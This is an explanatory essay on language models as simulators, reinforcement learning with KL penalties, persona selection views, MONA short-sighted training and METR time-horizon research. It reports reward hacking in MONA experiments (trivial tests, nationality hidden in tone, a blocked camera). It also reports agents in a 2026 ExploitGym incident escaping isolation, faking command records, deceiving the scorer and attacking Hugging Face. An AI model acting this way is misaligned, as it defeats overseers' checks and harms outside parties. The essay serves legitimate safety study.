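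Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong contributor, thought Habryka had misread the claim. Steiner took it to be about how the generated text evolves, not about what happens inside the network. A reply to *GPTs are predictors not imitators* similarly argues that people use "GPT" for two different things, only one of which deserves to be called a simulator.

Habryka answered that on this definition, almost any system that runs in steps is a simulator, including the game-playing program AlphaZero, which considers a game state by state. Steiner replied that AlphaZero lacks the flexibility that makes the idea useful. If you give it the first 20 moves of one of Magnus Carlsen's chess games, it won't continue in his style, because its training rewarded playing strong moves rather than imitating a player.

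Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered a rule of thumb that he thought the essay supported. Under this rule, you predict what a base model will write by working out which real process most likely produced the text so far, then asking what that process would produce next. He acknowledged that the rule is false taken literally, since a model can't factor a very large number just because the author of a text could. Habryka thought the rule merely described how the model was trained, and compared it to predicting AlphaZero's moves by looking for the ones most likely to win.

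Habryka blamed the word for several mistaken forecasts. He said some readers had ruled out base models being aware of their situation. Others had concluded that models could not exceed human performance because they only simulate humans, even on tasks where models had already exceeded it. Some thought that scaling up would only produce more faithful simulations, and so would carry almost no risk. Shah agreed that many people take the idea too far, but did not think the essay made these claims. He put some probability on disaster from a sufficiently powerful base model, for reasons like Christiano's.

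Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected instead that talk of simulation often gives a false sense of understanding. If someone asks why GPT-4 said something, answering that it was simulating a person who would say that explains almost nothing. Turner did credit the essay with pointing out how badly earlier speculation about oracles and agents had failed to predict what was coming.

Joe Collman shared Steiner's reading but worried that the wording "GPT is a simulator" suggests we know what the network is, including that it has no other aim and will not stop behaving like a simulator later. He preferred to say that GPT currently produces simulations. A deceptive predictor would also produce them while it waited to act on a hidden aim. Steiner's reading of the essay is the most reasonable one, and Collman's wording claims no more than that reading supports.

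### An agent that wants to play roles

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who experimented extensively with GPT-3, described the model differently. According to janus, he said that anyone who uses it for long enough starts to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing a lot of roles. This view and the simulator view explain the variety of characters equally well, but Branwen's also assumes an agent that plays them. janus called this agent an additional hypothesis and had seen no evidence for it.

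Yudkowsky uses a similar actress to make a point about skill. She can act out a man's errors because she understands him, whether or not she enjoys acting. But Branwen's description, taken literally, gives the actress a motive. An actress who cared about giving good performances would avoid parts she played badly, much as the anime image generator avoided drawing hands. janus was willing to call a text model trained that way "an agent who wants to roleplay accurately", because its training would reward it for choosing its parts, whereas a base model's training never lets it choose.

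janus later reported, after talking to Branwen, that his view was closer to seeing physics itself as an agent that minimises free energy, a quantity that physical systems tend to reduce. Almost anything that follows a law can count as an agent in this sense, so the description no longer implies a performer with plans. janus thought it might have a more specific implication, that a network which models the world well must learn the same kind of optimising computation that agents use. If so, a base model could contain much of the machinery for pursuing goals before any later training gave it one to pursue.

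## What reinforcement learning changes

Next-token training compares every prediction with existing text. In reinforcement learning, which much post-training uses, the model instead writes its own reply, a scorer gives the finished reply a number, and the optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in replies that score well. The scorer may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or a second network that predicts which of two replies people would prefer.

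### Credit for later results

As the earlier comparison of gradients showed, the reward counts towards every token in the text, so training can reinforce an early token because of something that happens much later.

Suppose a base model answers arithmetic questions. In 20 percent of its replies it writes out the working first, and 80 percent of those replies end with the right answer. In the rest it answers immediately and is right 30 percent of the time. Engineers then train it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Although only the answer is scored, each percentage point of probability that moves to writing out the working first raises the average reward by 0.005, so training will favour doing so. In next-token training on a fixed collection of the same replies, the best probability of writing out the working first would stay at 20 percent, whether or not the answers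 were right.

Reinforcement learning therefore ends consequence-blindness, but only within an episode, the stretch of text and actions that a reward covers. For a chatbot, an episode may be a single reply. For an agent that runs commands on a computer, it may include hundreds of commands and everything the computer sends back, so training can reward the agent for changing files or other programs. Events after the episode don't affect its reward.

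Developers can produce the same effect without reinforcement learning by having the model write many replies, keeping the ones that graders rate highly, and training on those with ordinary log loss. If they keep only the right answers in the arithmetic example, 40 percent of the remaining replies begin by showing the working, and the model learns to begin that way twice as often as before. The loss formula is unchanged, but the model wrote the training text and the graders selected it by outcome.

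### The penalty for moving away from the base model

A model that maximises reward alone should give all its probability to the highest-scoring text, so a model rewarded for good stories would tell everyone the same story. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

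To prevent this, engineers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π₀ is the base model's distribution over texts and π is the distribution of the model in training, the objective is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier analysis of log loss, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this objective is

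π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for text x and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, the sequences of states an agent passes through during a task.

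Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. The base model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.1, and the first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the second reply's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, which gives it a weight of 0.74 against 0.9 for the first. After normalizing, the second reply has a probability of 0.45.

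| Penalty strength β | Multiplier for the second reply | New probability of the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

The same formula also gives the probabilities of single tokens. The multiplier for an opening is the average of exp(r / β) over the base model's possible continuations. In the arithmetic example, with β at 0.5, the average is 6.1 for replies that open with working and 2.9 for the others, so the probability of opening with working rises from 0.2 to 0.34. This multiplier plays the same role as the look-ahead value in the earlier example about accountants, except that it depends on how well the continuations score as well as how common they are.

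### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference. The base model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r / β) is the evidence, and the trained model gives the updated probabilities. If the base model is a simulator, the reward does roughly what a prompt does. Rewarding patient and accurate answers raises the probability of text by patient and accurate writers, whom the base model could already simulate.

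The reading is clearest for a strict rule, such as never swearing. The target is then the base model's distribution with every text that contains swearing removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Developers could sample from it without further training by discarding each reply that contains a swear word and drawing another. This procedure only narrows the range of characters who appear, and doesn't give the network an aim.

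This reading becomes less informative as the penalty shrinks. Suppose the base model gives a reply a probability of one in a billion, and that reply earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The formula raises its probability to about one in 18 million when β is 0.25, and to 99 percent when β is 0.04. The formula still describes an update of the base model at the lower value, but the reward determines almost all of the result, and the human writing behind the prior has very little influence. Hubinger and colleagues compare a weak penalty to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

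They also report that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. If engineers limit change only by stopping, the model can move further the longer they train it.

A model will almost never sample a one-in-a-billion reply, so training can't select it directly. Training has to reinforce slightly better replies, sample from the altered model, and repeat. Over a long run, the optimiser may build computations that the base model did not have. The formula gives the best distribution over texts, but it doesn't describe the network that produces them. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary, and it doesn't explain, for example, why the average reward in one set of experiments grew roughly with the square root of the divergence.

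### The 2022 steering test

In 2022, Evan R. Murphy and a co-author tested whether fine-tuned models avoid a harmless token that leads to something unpleasant. They used four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. A typical prompt asked the model to choose at random between answer A, a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and answer B, a polite offer of help. The researchers recorded only the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B", which are harmless in themselves.

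Over 1,088 such prompts, three of the four fine-tuned models clearly favoured the letter of the polite answer. The base versions of GPT-3 showed almost no preference, and the fine-tuned models showed almost none when both answers were polite or both were abusive. The prompts combined about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so they were much less varied than their number suggests. The researchers advised readers to assume wider margins of error than the ones they had calculated.

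Murphy and a co-author wanted to show that these models sacrifice accuracy on the present token for the sake of later ones. They later realised that a short-sighted model could produce the same result, because the letter "A" appears next to abuse in the prompt and a model could learn to avoid such letters without considering what it would write next.

They had also believed that the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained most of them on human demonstrations and on model replies that graders had given the top score. Selecting finished replies can favour an opening because of what follows it, as in the arithmetic example, so the test was still relevant to training on results, but it did not test reinforcement learning.

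A commenter raised a more basic objection, that a base model that only predicts text would pass the test if the prompt said the following conversation contains nothing offensive. A good predictor would avoid "A" because that letter makes an inoffensive conversation less likely. Murphy replied that evidence of far-sightedness would have to come from prompts without such a statement. He also described a follow-up to check whether models avoid the abusive answer more strongly when the prompt implies that they will have to repeat it in full. The post gives no results for it.

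Another commenter thought that fine-tuning mostly makes use of predictions about the future that the base model already makes. The planning experiments described earlier partly support this, since base models also chose "an" to suit a noun they had not yet written. If the commenter is right, no such behaviour could prove that fine-tuning had created a new kind of network. The test can show that a preference about outcomes now affects the model's choices, but not whether the preference belongs to a character or to the network.

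### Whether the character or the network has the goals

Marks and colleagues propose a persona selection model, in which the goals in an assistant's behaviour belong to the Assistant, the simulated character that post-training refines. They describe a range of views on how far this is true.

At one end is the operating system view, in which the network runs the simulation but has no aims, just as a computer's operating system runs programs without having aims. At the other end is the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the network has its own goals, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them.

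The router view lies between these, and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows about the Games and lies. Or it might play a truthful Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies, because Alice is never asked about the Games and Bob doesn't know about them.

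Much of the evidence for the persona selection model concerns how the effects of training in one area spread to others. Models trained to write insecure code when asked for ordinary code also begin to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly inserts security holes is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes a malicious character more likely. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear.

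Evidence from inside the networks is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits, and Marks and colleagues cite findings that prompts and fine-tuning change a model's traits through the same patterns. In GPT-4o, one feature that strongly controls the wider misbehaviour is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters.

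Post-trained models also behave much like base models outside a conversation. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation markers, it continued them as part of a data file for a programming notebook. We might expect a network that was always pursuing its own goals behind the Assistant to show some sign of them there.

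Most of these findings on how behaviour spreads come from fine-tuning on example answers, so it is unclear how well they apply to long reinforcement learning. People who think that reinforcement learning can build aims into the network can point to programs that learned chess and Go starting from random parameters, without human games. These programs had no characters to draw on, yet they learned to pursue victory with superhuman skill. Marks and colleagues accept that this kind of agency does not belong to a character. They expect a language model to reuse its characters instead, because it already has them and because an assistant's training rewards behaviour that a helpful person could plausibly show.

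Researchers have not settled whether post-training creates new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. A comparison of base and post-trained networks found features that existed only after post-training, but these made up less than 1 percent of the total.

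The result hardest to reconcile with a strict version of the persona view comes from a coin-flip experiment. In a prompt written as a user's message, the user promised the model one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and the message broke off just before the result. Heads led to an easy probability question, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails led to writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88 percent of the time and with "tails" 1 percent of the time. The preference for the result that led to the probability question appeared across 50 versions of the prompt, including ones with heads and tails swapped. The base model typically gave each result about half of the probability.

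The Assistant was not speaking here, and the outcome of a coin flip should not depend on anyone's preferences. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences. A defender of the operating system view can answer that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other voices the model produces. The model may also have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way, much as the commenter's base model would predict an inoffensive conversation. The experiment shows that post-trained models are no longer pure predictors of the original data, but it doesn't settle who has the preference.

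For ordinary chat assistants, the character account explains more of the evidence, including oddities that no training would reward. For instance, when researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about a secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, a cliché in writing about dangerous AI. The account is less secure for agents that have had much more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues say that much larger-scale training would give a network more opportunity to develop agency outside any character. They had not noticed their account becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression.

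### Keeping the optimisation short-sighted on purpose

If rewards for distant results teach an agent undesirable long plans, developers could limit how far ahead the rewards reach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this while still training agents to do useful things over many steps. They call it MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

At each step, such as a single reply or command, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise

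reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. An agent can therefore learn to take early steps that help with later work, but only if the overseer can see why they help. A step gets no extra reward for benefits that nobody foresaw.

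Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. MONA restores consequence-blindness only between steps. A step may contain hundreds of tokens, and the first token still gets credit for what the rest achieve. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

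The researchers were mainly concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where an early action could set up a later hack.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both results held over ten training runs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, and they think this subtly affected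 what it learned.

The second setting involved loan applications. The agent first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent avoided the penalty almost entirely but still scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh and an English applicant with identical finances, it described the English applicant's figures in more doubtful terms. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

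In the third setting, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box, but the agent could block it with one box and then collect the reward twice. The researchers varied the training horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. The agent was more likely to learn to block the camera when the horizon was longer. It pushed in a single box, as intended, when the horizon was one step and the overseer was accurate.

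The source of the approval matters. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would later make. The agent soon learned to covertly pass the nationality to the copy. The approval had in effect become a reward for results, and the hack returned even though the optimisation was still short-sighted.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as a program that contains the expected test answers instead of calculating them. It also lowers performance, because an agent can't learn excellent plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They also warn that it only removes an incentive. If post-training has given a model a character, that character may lead the model to pursue hacks that the reinforcement learning never encouraged. The earlier experiments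 with simple learners also suggest caution, since one algorithm set to ignore future rewards still behaved in some runs as if they counted.

### Agents that work for hours

Developers now train and sell agents for the kind of long task that MONA would restrict. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long professionals take to complete software, machine learning and security tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long professionals take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

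In the most recent entry in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. To succeed, an agent has to keep one aim through many failures, which none of the experiments on latent planning required.

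An incident in July 2026 showed how persistent such agents can be. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a given weakness to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed, based on about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages.

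The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they worked out how to generate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. They assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI had never put such a check in place, but hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive it. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records of commands.

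On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

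These agents pursued their tasks for hours, and together they kept projects going for days. Post-training had already rewarded the models for results, so their behaviour can't show that next-token training produces long-range aims, and it doesn't count against the argument that such training gives models no reason to form them. But it does show that the argument offers little reassurance about the systems companies now build from predictors.

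Even with these transcripts, it is hard to tell whether the goal belonged to a character or to the network. Most of the activity was aimed at getting a passing score, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had taught the models to do whatever raises the score. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's post on Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for that.

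But some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. A reward for an agent's own result gives it no reason to do this, though many of those recruited had little chance of passing anyway. Loyalty to colleagues is easy to explain as a human trait the Assistant inherited from the training data. It could also be a habit learned in reinforcement learning, if sharing information raised scores. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, but METR's investigation did not cover that period or how the behaviour arose.

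Before METR began this investigation, it had called for broader ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. These would examine, among other things, whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Researchers could test this by giving the same impossible tasks to copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training. If the cheating appeared only after a certain run, they could repeat that run with shorter episodes or different rewards and see whether it still appeared.
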